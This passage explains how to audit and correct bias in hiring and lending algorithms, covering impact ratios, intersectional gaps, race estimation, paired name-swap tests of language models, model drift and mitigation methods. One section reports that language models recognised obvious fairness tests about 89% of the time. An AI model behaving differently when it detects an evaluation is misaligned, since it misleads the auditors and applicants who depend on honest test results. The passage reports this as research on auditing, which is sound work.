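The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unlawful because they press employers to make decisions based on race. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its own hiring regulations. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes an EEOC plan to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change projected to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate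 Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, evidently these, has gone to the White House for review. The statute has not changed, and the ratio is still useful as an easily computed warning sign.

### Combinations of groups

A system can treat men and women equally, and groups A and B equally, and still treat some combinations of gender and group badly. In this example, the figures are selection rates, and the four combinations have equal numbers of applicants.

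| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Women | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Both sexes | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A tester who checked sex and group separately would find an impact ratio of exactly 1 each time, but the ratio for women in group B compared with women in group A is 0.6. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

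One remedy is to test every combination of traits, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial groups, three age bands and disability or none make 60 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average about 33 per combination. Even if the system had no bias, about three of the 60 comparisons would cross the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. A tester can reduce these false alarms by requiring a z-score of about 3.3 instead of 2, but then the selection rate for a group of 33 would have to differ from everyone else's by nearly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant.

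Kearns and colleagues proposed searching for the worst-treated combination instead of listing them all. In effect, a second learning algorithm looks for a rule, based on protected traits, that picks out people whom the system treats differently from the rest. They proved that this search can be intractable in the worst case, but found that ordinary learning algorithms did it well enough in practice. They also weighted each gap by the size of the group:

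share of all people in the group × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ limit

Women in group B are a quarter of the applicants, and their rate is 10 points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. A group with 2% of the applicants and a rate 30 points below the overall rate scores 0.006. With a limit of 0.01, the test would flag the gap for women in group B but not the larger gap for the smaller group. This reduces false alarms from tiny groups, but it also allows severe harm to them. A company that wants to protect a small group has to collect more data about it.

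### When nobody has recorded the group

Many companies do not know which group each applicant belongs to, and American employers may soon have fewer demographic records. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. According to the National Law Review, it also plans to stop requiring records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

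The simplest solution is to ask people which groups they belong to, explain that the answer is for testing only, and store it where neither the model nor the recruiters can access it. Some people will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. A developer can also recruit volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did for its tests of face recognition.

Otherwise testers have to estimate. For race in the United States, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009. American regulators have used it to check car loans, for which lenders generally may not ask a borrower's race. It starts from census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives:

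P(race ∣ surname, place) ∝ P(race ∣ surname) × P(place ∣ race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a neighbourhood is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood rate gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the chance that a resident with this surname is Black is 1.8 / 2.2, or 82%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to address. It works best for groups with distinctive surnames, as Hispanic and Asian Americans often have, and works poorly for people of mixed race.

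Mistakes in these guesses can hide a gap. Suppose the guesses are wrong for a random 20% of each group in the hiring example. The apparent selection rates become 46% and 34%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.74. If the true rates were 50% and 35%, the ratio would appear to be 0.81 instead of 0.7, and the screen would pass.

They can also exaggerate a gap, because address is related to income as well as race. Suppose half of group B lives in segregated districts, where the screen selects 20% of them, and the other half lives elsewhere, where it selects 40%. If the method assigns only the people in segregated districts to group B, the apparent ratio is 0.43.

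In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues used mortgage applications to examine two ways of measuring the gap between groups when race has to be estimated. Assigning each person to a group if their estimated probability passed a threshold generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that varied a lot with the threshold. Counting each person fractionally, for example as 0.82 of a Black applicant, tended to understate it. A tester can report both figures to show how much the result depends on the method, and check the estimates against a smaller sample of people who have stated their race.

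A guess that is good enough for comparing averages may be wrong about any one person, so it should not affect what happens to them, although it did at St George's.

### Searching until something passes

A programmer who chose the standard after testing the hiring screen could truthfully report that the screen passed on precision and false negative rates, and omit that it failed on selection rates and false positive rates. In *D-hacking* (2024), Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall warn about a related practice, in which developers select a model because it looks fair on one particular sample. The name is short for discrimination-hacking and comes from "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks significant.

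Suppose a screening program selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.75. In a random sample of 200 people from each group, the measured ratio will reach 0.8 and pass about a third of the time. If a tester draws ten such samples and reports the best, the chance of a pass is about 98%. Much the same can happen, without any intent to cheat, when a team builds many equally biased models and keeps whichever has the best ratio on the test data. The chosen model will be no fairer in use than the others.

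Raghavan and Kim describe a common routine that carries this risk, in which developers compare selection rates, remove inputs that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Firms call this a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, but it may also be a way to avoid lawsuits, since a plaintiff has little basis for a claim against a model that passes the expected test. Raghavan and Kim also worry that developers who focus on improving the statistic will stop asking why the gap arose.

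Searching for a less biased model is still worthwhile. Black, Gillis and Hall are concerned about whether the improvement lasts beyond the sample, not about the search itself. The usual protection is to reserve a final set of test cases before the search begins and use it only once, on the chosen model. If that model fails, the team needs a new set to test the next one. The record should include every model and measure the team tried, so that readers can tell whether a pass came from one planned test or was the best of fifty attempts. It should also give the number of people in each group and the gaps the test was too small to detect.

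### What software can do

Free toolkits do most of the arithmetic. The best known are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360. A programmer supplies the decisions, the true outcomes and each person's group, and the software returns each group's selection and error rates, and the gaps between groups. Both toolkits also include methods for reducing these gaps.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, points out that users of fairness toolkits must assemble the audit themselves, and that group rates cannot identify which of tens of thousands of decisions were unfair. A toolkit also cannot check whether the labels are sound or the test cases resemble real applicants. Because it can produce dozens of measures in minutes, users can easily find one that the system passes.

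Watkins and Chen criticise toolkits for building in the four-fifths rule under the name "disparate impact". In law, disparate impact involves arguing about the right comparison group, the cause of the gap, the employer's reasons and the alternatives. A programmer who sees a function with this name return 0.85 could easily conclude that the system is lawful.

Research has not yet filled these gaps. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies and found that most focused on group measures and on adjusting a model's output after training. Fewer studies addressed the root causes of bias or the early stages of a project, and few of the proposed solutions were nearly ready for industry.

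New York City requires independent audits of some hiring tools, but outside auditors may only be able to submit cases and see the results. Estimating one group's selection rate to within five points takes up to about 385 cases, so testing 60 combinations of traits could take about 23,000. A company may refuse to answer that many queries for fear that someone will use the answers to copy its model.

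Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to reduce that number. Their method uses the system's answers so far to choose the next cases, favouring those that reveal most about how the system treats one group compared with another. It learns only these comparisons, without reconstructing the whole model. It then estimates the largest gap between any two groups and describes the kinds of people among whom that gap is widest.

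A company might also change its answers to hide bias when the audit starts to find it. A more robust version of the method still works if the chance of a false answer stays below one half, but a company could still deceive auditors by giving them an entirely different system. Like the impact ratio, the method compares average decisions, so auditors cannot use it to learn whether rejected people were qualified.

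## What does a test show when only the person's group is changed?

A paired test changes only a sign of group membership to find out whether a decision depends on an applicant's group. Auditors can use it even if they don't know which applicants were qualified. Joe Collier needed only one pair at St George's, because the program followed fixed rules and the penalty was large. If the effect is small, or the system's answers vary, a paired test may need thousands of pairs.

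### From employers to software

Economists first used paired tests on human employers. In a well-known experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, some under White-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones. The White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

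In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters describe a much larger experiment, in which they sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American employers. A distinctively Black name made an employer 2.1 percentage points less likely, on average, to contact the applicant. The gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A summary by the research centre J-PAL, *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, adds that gender-neutral pronouns and LGBTQ+ club membership made no significant difference.

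Researchers can hardly ask an employer to judge the same CV twice under different names without revealing the experiment, but a tester can change one input to a program and run the case again as often as necessary. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, automated this with a program called Themis. It generates cases from a description of a valid application, changes one characteristic in each, and reports the share of cases in which the decision changes. The test only checks whether the two outputs match, so nobody has to supply the right decision.

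Galhotra and colleagues used Themis to test 20 systems trained on income or credit data, 12 of which used methods meant to prevent discrimination. One of the 12 was supposed to treat men and women alike, and its selection rates for them differed by only 0.52 percentage points. But changing a person's sex reversed its decision in 11.27% of cases. This didn't show up in the selection rates because the reversals that favoured men nearly cancelled out those that favoured women. Changing a person's race reversed 38.4% of the same system's decisions.

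### One test, step by step

Gao and colleagues tested language models on screening job applicants. They took 6,006 real American job postings, mostly for entry-level work, and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

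They drew the names at random from long-established lists. Without random or balanced assignment, the weaker CVs may end up under one group's names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe how this happened in one part of their own study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points, but their applications were weaker to begin with. Among comparable applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

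A tester should also run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the answer. Gao and colleagues set it to zero, which makes answers as consistent as possible, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that even this does not guarantee identical answers. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran each model 20 times on each CV at the same setting.

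GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs only the White-named candidate got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named one did.

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

standard error = √[953 + 443 − (953 − 443)² / 24,024] / 24,024 = 0.155 percentage points

The standard error is how much chance would typically move the gap. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the gap, from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Gao and colleagues got the same range with a method that allows for the four pairs from each posting being related.

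Pairing makes the estimate much more precise because both candidates in a pair have the same qualifications. If a model accepted half of all candidates, comparing two unrelated groups of 24,024 people would give a range about three times as wide.

The 1,396 pairs with different answers are 5.8% of the total, the kind of figure Themis reports. It can reveal biases that cancel out in the gap, but it also counts random changes. A model that returns a yes for a borderline CV half the time, whatever the name, will give different answers in half of the pairs. To allow for this, a tester can submit the same version twice and see how often the answer changes.

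### Do language models favour some names?

Some early tests found a preference for White-sounding names. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that White-associated names did better in 85% of those comparisons. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is close to the average gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers.

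Of the 13 later models in Gao and colleagues' audit, however, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The researchers also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. Of the 12 later models in this comparison, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
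|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None clear | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | None clear |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None clear | None clear |

The test included so many models that the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make later models behave better first reversed the bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for the older pattern comes from one model.

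The result can also depend on what the tester asks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports tests from a 2024 thesis on models that are now old. The models were more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, but most recommended lower pay for women.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five models estimate a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

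However, the male and female versions differed in more than names and pronouns. They also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Keita and colleagues therefore varied the name line and the descriptions separately on 300 of the CVs, using four of the models. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions, which a real employer might consider relevant.

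### Can the wording of an advertisement change the result?

Gao and colleagues used the same instructions throughout. Kitahara and Yamaguchi instead varied the job advertisement in tests of six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The researchers reported in September 2026 that some wording lowered the scores of women and non-White candidates.

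For race, each advertisement came in two versions with the same job title. One welcomed applicants from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". The average scores were:

| Advertisement | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| Cultural fit | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |
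| Drop | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

A paired test compares candidates for the same job. Here, White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings, though Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the larger drops a penalty for non-White candidates. Mistral was an exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones with the cultural-fit wording.

The result for women is similar. Their average was 7.53 for advertisements with words like "supportive" and 6.72 for those with words like "competitive". Men scored 7.11 and 6.85, so women were 0.42 points ahead with the first kind of advertisement and 0.13 behind with the second. Wording affects the scores, and an audit that uses only one advertisement could miss this. But these averages are weak evidence that the models would reject women or non-White candidates in favour of equally qualified men or White candidates.

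The studies differ in ways that could affect the results. Gao and colleagues signalled race through names on profiles with education and work history. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated the candidate's race outright and gave no background, so the models had little else to go on. In a related experiment, where the models played job seekers, cultural-fit wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when the job seeker's race was unspecified and by 1.60 points when the job seeker was Black. The explicit label therefore explains part of the effect, although the researchers did not test names instead.

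The tasks also differed, since Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked whether to recommend a job to a person, not whether to interview the person for it. If an advertisement says that it welcomes underrepresented candidates, a model might reasonably recommend the job more strongly to them. Adding realistic details to a prompt can also change the results. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which this produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

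Finally, small models may be more biased. In Gao and colleagues' audit, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while a later Llama model with 70 billion parameters had no clear gap. This is only one comparison, and the two models differ in more than size. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run both designs on the same models.

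### When the test is too obvious

Vohra and Ravikiran kept the models the same and changed the form of the question. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the test, a model rated one person, gave a yes or no, or ranked four people.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between White and other applicants showed a significant gap after adjustment for the number of tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, and the data ruled out an average gap much above half a percentage point. This is good evidence against a large bias in these models under these conditions, though the hiring tests used only 12 basic CVs.

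When four candidates had identical CVs and differed only in race-linked names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie doesn't show whether race affects the rankings. When asked what such a request was for, the models identified it as a fairness test about 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran got more useful results by spreading the names evenly over CVs of different quality. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only about 2% of the time.

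The order of the candidates can matter as much as their names. In these rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest effect of any group of names, though the difference could be chance. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. When they showed two CVs together, all four of their models chose the stronger one much more often if it came second, and two chose it less than half the time if it came first. Testers who compare candidates side by side therefore need to try every order or randomise it.

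### What a paired test can miss

A system can pass the test on every pair and still produce very unequal results. For example, the model that penalised club members did not use anyone's group, so it would pass while selecting 95% of group A and 40% of group B for interviews. The hospital software did not use race, so it would pass too.

A tester could change the club as well as the group, but must then decide which inputs are signs of group membership and which are fair grounds for a decision. Barach proposes resetting a chosen list of traits and proxies to the advantaged group's values, then scoring the person again. This can identify individual decisions that those inputs changed, but it misses any proxy not on the list. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to four fifths, because inputs that Barach had treated as merit were also related to group.

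Proxies are harder to list when the input is free text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which the prose of CVs still revealed the writer's group after identifying details were removed, and other work in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions. Swapping the name on a CV leaves the prose unchanged, so the test cannot show whether a model responds to how the person writes.

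Keita and colleagues note that a name may suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that gives lower scores to a set of Black names may be responding partly to the social class they suggest. The people with those names lose out either way, but the remedy may differ. The title "Mrs." also reveals that a woman is or has been married, and using it instead of "Ms." changed GPT-3.5's pay gap between men and women by about $500.

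A test can miss bias if the signal of a person's group is too weak for the model to detect. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group that each version of a CV was meant to represent. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A tester who finds no gap should check that the model detected the difference between the two versions.

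The average gap may also be a poor predictor of how a particular applicant is scored. Roy and colleagues put Indian surnames on CVs and found no significant difference in scores between surnames linked to disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. Yet one model scored the same CV at 55 for "Pooja Nadar", whose surname they class as disadvantaged, and at 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". In another case, the CV with the disadvantaged surname scored higher. The researchers picked out these examples after seeing the results, so the differences may reflect random variation rather than caste. Either way, a company that interviewed everyone who scored above 60 would interview Duraisamy but not Nadar, for no good reason.

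Matching outputs don't show that a decision is correct. A screen that rejects everybody passes every paired test, and so does one that ignores qualifications and selects people by CV length. Programmers therefore also need to compare selection and error rates between groups of real applicants.

### When the model changes

Many employers use a language model that another company runs. That company can change or withdraw the model, and the employer's test results may then no longer apply.

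Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to fund invented start-ups whose founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the only one still available in the same way was an OpenAI model whose name included a date to mark it as a fixed version.

Facchini sent this model the same prompts as before. The model's preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over White American ones had fallen from 0.30 to zero. No single change was conclusive under the strictest test, but together the nine effects Facchini measured had changed more than chance would explain. These were investment decisions, and an elite degree is not a protected trait, but a hiring audit could go out of date in the same way.

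Replacement models also favoured elite founders, but the form of the bias sometimes changed. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its replacement funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

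Employers may get little warning of such changes. Facchini reviewed six companies' policies and found that promised notice ranged from no minimum to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model, although their general policy was six. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch on its website, but nothing in the model's answers showed it.

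New York City accepts a hiring tool's audit for up to a year, but Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and wants providers to state the exact model version with every response. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can decide when to change it, but a new prompt or a switch from rating candidates to ranking them still calls for another test. Employers that rely on a provider may not hear about every change, so they can keep their test pairs and rerun some of them regularly.

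## What can be changed when a test finds bias, and does it work?

Once a test has found a gap that chance cannot explain, a programmer can change the data, the training or the way scores become decisions. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications on such changes. Most mitigation methods take the label as given, so a programmer should check the label and the data before trying more mathematical methods. Not releasing the system is an option at every stage.

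### Correct the label or collect better data

When the hospital researchers changed the label from cost to flare-ups of illness, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled. In the hiring example, a check suggested that about 100 of the 640 rejected applicants from group B whom the company had labelled unqualified could do the job. The company could ask experienced staff to reassess all 640 and then retrain the screen on the corrected labels. This is slow and expensive, but no other remedy corrects the individual labels that were wrong.

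Sometimes the right label has been recorded, but not for the people the model may be misjudging. The bank in an earlier example refused everyone in group B who had taken a year off work, because its model put their chance of default at 14% when it was really 5%. The bank can't discover this while it refuses them all, but it could lend to 100 of them as an experiment. If the model is right, about 14 will default and the bank will lose £4,000. If the true rate is 5%, about five will default and the bank will make £5,000. The difference in defaults is large enough that the bank would probably learn which rate was closer to the truth. The borrowers would also bear some of the risk.

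### Reweight the examples

If better labels are out of reach, a programmer can make some examples count for more than others in training. A common method gives each person this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In the hiring example, each group makes up half of the applicants, and 40% of all applicants are qualified.

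| | People | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 500 | (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.25 = 0.8 | 400 |
| Group A, unqualified | 500 | (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.25 = 1.2 | 600 |
| Group B, qualified | 300 | (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.15 = 1.33 | 400 |
| Group B, unqualified | 700 | (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.35 = 0.86 | 600 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 40%, so the model gains nothing from working out who belongs to which.

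This weighting can remove a proxy that nobody has noticed. In the club example, where the model learned to penalise club members, the hiring rates were also 50% and 30%, so the same weights apply. After weighting, the hired members count as (25 × 0.8) + (180 × 1.33) = 260 out of 650, and the hired non-members as 540 out of 1,350. Both rates are 40%, so the penalty for membership disappears.

Reweighting works so well there because prejudice caused the whole gap. If the base rates of 50% and 30% are accurate, the weighted data misstate the share of qualified applicants in each group, and the model will tend to underestimate group A and overestimate group B. Reweighting also doesn't correct anyone's label. Suppose 100 qualified people in group B are wrongly labelled unqualified. The weighted total of qualified people in that group matches the true number, 400, but only because the method counts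 the 300 already labelled qualified more heavily. The model still learns from the other 100 that people like them can't do the job.

### Constrain the training

Another approach adds a limit on the gap to the goal of training. Suppose one possible model is wrong about 16% of applicants and has a gap of 20 percentage points between groups, and another is wrong about 18% and has a gap of 4. The programmer allows a gap of 5 points and charges a penalty for anything above it:

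total cost = error + penalty × (gap above the limit)

With a penalty of 0.1, the first model's total is 16 + (0.1 × 15) = 17.5, which is better than the second model's 18. With a penalty of 0.2, the first model's total rises to 19, so the second model is better.

In 2018, Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published a widely used algorithm for reducing bias during training. It trains a model, measures the gap between groups, and raises the penalty if the gap is too large. It then converts the penalty into new weights on the training examples and trains again, repeating the cycle many times. The finished system can be a random mixture of the models from different rounds, so two identical applicants may get different answers.

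The algorithm needs each person's group during training but not when assessing an applicant, which makes it easier to defend in law. But this difference may be smaller than it looks. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites work by Michael Lohaus and others in which several methods for equalising selection rates made much the same decisions about individuals, even though only some explicitly treat groups differently.

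### Set a separate cut-off for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro's method changes the cut-off after training, without changing the model. Suppose the hiring screen selects everyone who scores 60 or more, and corrected labels show that it misses 160 of the 400 qualified people in group B, compared with 100 of 500 in group A. If 80 of those 160 scored between 50 and 59, lowering group B's cut-off to 50 makes the false negative rate 20% in both groups. Any unqualified people in group B who scored between 50 and 59 also get interviews.

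To equalise the false positive rates as well, the method may have to decide some cases by lottery, because no single pair of cut-offs will match both rates. Allowing a small gap in the rates can make the lottery unnecessary, as a tolerance of five percentage points did in an example from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023).

With separate cut-offs, an applicant from group A who scores 55 can be rejected while one from group B with the same score gets an interview, purely because of their groups. This is disparate treatment, and since 1991 American law has expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. Many people would think it wrong even if it were legal. Separate cut-offs have a good defence when the company has evidence that the screen is worse at recognising ability in group B, so that a 55 does not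 mean the same thing for both applicants. But the same evidence would help the company build a better screen, which nobody would have reason to object to.

### How well do these methods work?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared 17 methods, counting variants, on eight tasks such as predicting income, reoffending and credit risk. They tried nearly every method with seven kinds of model and repeated each combination 50 times. The methods significantly reduced bias in 46% of cases and significantly reduced the quality of predictions in 53%. In 25% of cases they made both bias and prediction quality worse.

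How often bias fell depended heavily on how it was measured. The gap between groups in selection rates shrank in 59% of cases, but the gap in overall error rates shrank in only 24%. The method that reduced bias most often, in 71% of cases, rewrites the data to hide each person's group, but it also seriously worsened predictions in 89% of cases.

Damage to predictions matters because anyone can shrink a gap by making a system worse. Changing a random half of the hiring screen's decisions to "reject" lowers the selection rates from 50% and 30% to 25% and 15%. This halves the gap, but the impact ratio stays at 0.6, accuracy drops from 84% to 72%, and nobody is better off. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this kind of deliberate damage as a baseline and measured how often each method did better. Reweighting did best, either beating the baseline or improving both fairness and predictions in 77%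 of cases, compared with 13% for the worst method. Even with reweighting, fairness and predictions both got worse in 12% of cases.

Cruz and Hardt ranked the methods differently. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on large sets of American census data, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. They then took the most accurate model for each task and gave each racial group its own cut-off. For any permitted gap in error rates, this approach was at least as accurate as every other method they tried. It also took far less computing than Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, which was about ten times slower than ordinary training.

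In the earlier comparison, Hardt's method was among those that most often harmed predictions. The most likely reason is that standard software forces the error rates to be exactly equal, while many other methods leave some gap between them. Cruz and Hardt compared all the methods at the same permitted gap. They also allowed for differences in the quality of the underlying models, which can make a mitigation method look better than it is. On three of their five census tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method, apparently because that method produced better scores.

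The result is convincing for tabular data when the label is sound, equal error rates are the right aim, and the law allows separate cut-offs for different groups. In hiring, the law usually doesn't allow them, even if the other conditions hold, so reweighting or constrained training is more practical there.

Language models have not made the older methods obsolete. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight traditional methods with eight that describe each person to a language model in words and show it a few carefully chosen examples. On average, the traditional methods had gaps between groups about half as large and 11.1% higher accuracy. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, but stronger models did not change the result. Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because their test data, unlike real applicant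 pools, contained equal numbers from each group and of each outcome. Balancing the test data this way improved the measured fairness by 36% to 138%.

### When equality makes people worse off

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the second case "levelling down" when the better-off group's loss doesn't help the worse-off group.

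Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it identifies 90% of the white patients who will develop the disease and 70% of the Black patients who will. The hospital raises the second figure to 80% by flagging more borderline Black patients, but going further would cause too many false alarms. It could still close the gap by no longer flagging some borderline white patients, until the system identified only 80% of the white patients who will develop cancer. The system would then miss another 100 of every 1,000 such patients, and no Black patient would benefit.

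Software can make two groups' results more equal by making one group's results worse, even if nobody intends it. Most fairness standards require two rates to be equal without specifying how high they should be, so a screen that selects nobody has perfectly equal selection rates. Programmers usually ask for equality at the smallest loss of accuracy, and changing borderline decisions in both groups loses the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples for the toolkits Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, making small changes to the Fairlearn example. In each case the disadvantaged group's results improved and the other group's got worse. Fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, so a user could easily miss the loss.

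In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks with data in tables and found the same pattern. Gains for the disadvantaged group came with losses for the other, and larger gains came with larger losses. In research on image recognition, by contrast, many methods made the results worse for every group.

Losses like these are not always levelling down. If a company can hold only 800 interviews, every extra interview for group B means one fewer for group A, so the company must decide who should get them. Cancer warnings aren't limited in this way, although follow-up scans may be.

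Mittelstadt and colleagues would set a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal results. The hospital could require the system to identify at least 85% of future cancers in each group, then look for the model that does this with the fewest false alarms. White patients would lose nothing they needed, and the downside, extra scans, would be visible. Chen, Li and colleagues tried something similar by applying a mitigation method only to the disadvantaged group. This left the other group's results unchanged and raised the overall selection rate by about one person in 100. Because it uses a different procedure for each group, it faces the same objection as separate cut-offs.

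### Search for a less discriminatory alternative

Reducing a gap does not always make a model less accurate, because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Here is the hiring screen, with its original labels, beside an invented alternative.

| | Current, A | Current, B | Alternative, A | Alternative, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 400 | 240 | 370 | 270 |
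| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 60 | 130 | 30 |
| Unqualified, selected | 100 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 640 | 430 | 610 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 44% | 36% |

Both screens are right 84% of the time, but the alternative raises the impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.82. A company that cared only about accuracy and selection rates would have no reason to keep the first screen. However, the alternative rejects 26% of qualified people in group A and 10% in group B, so it would fail the five-point limit on the difference in false negative rates that the company set before testing.

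Arithmetic alone doesn't rule out finding a screen that is as accurate as the current one and has no gap in selection rates. Evening out a perfect screen's 500 and 300 selections takes at least 200 wrong decisions, which leaves an accuracy of 90%, and the current screen is right only 84% of the time. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove a general version of this result in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* and conclude that a company can rarely claim a gap was unavoidable at its screen's level of accuracy. They also warn that a mathematically possible screen can be impossible to build from the information on an application form.

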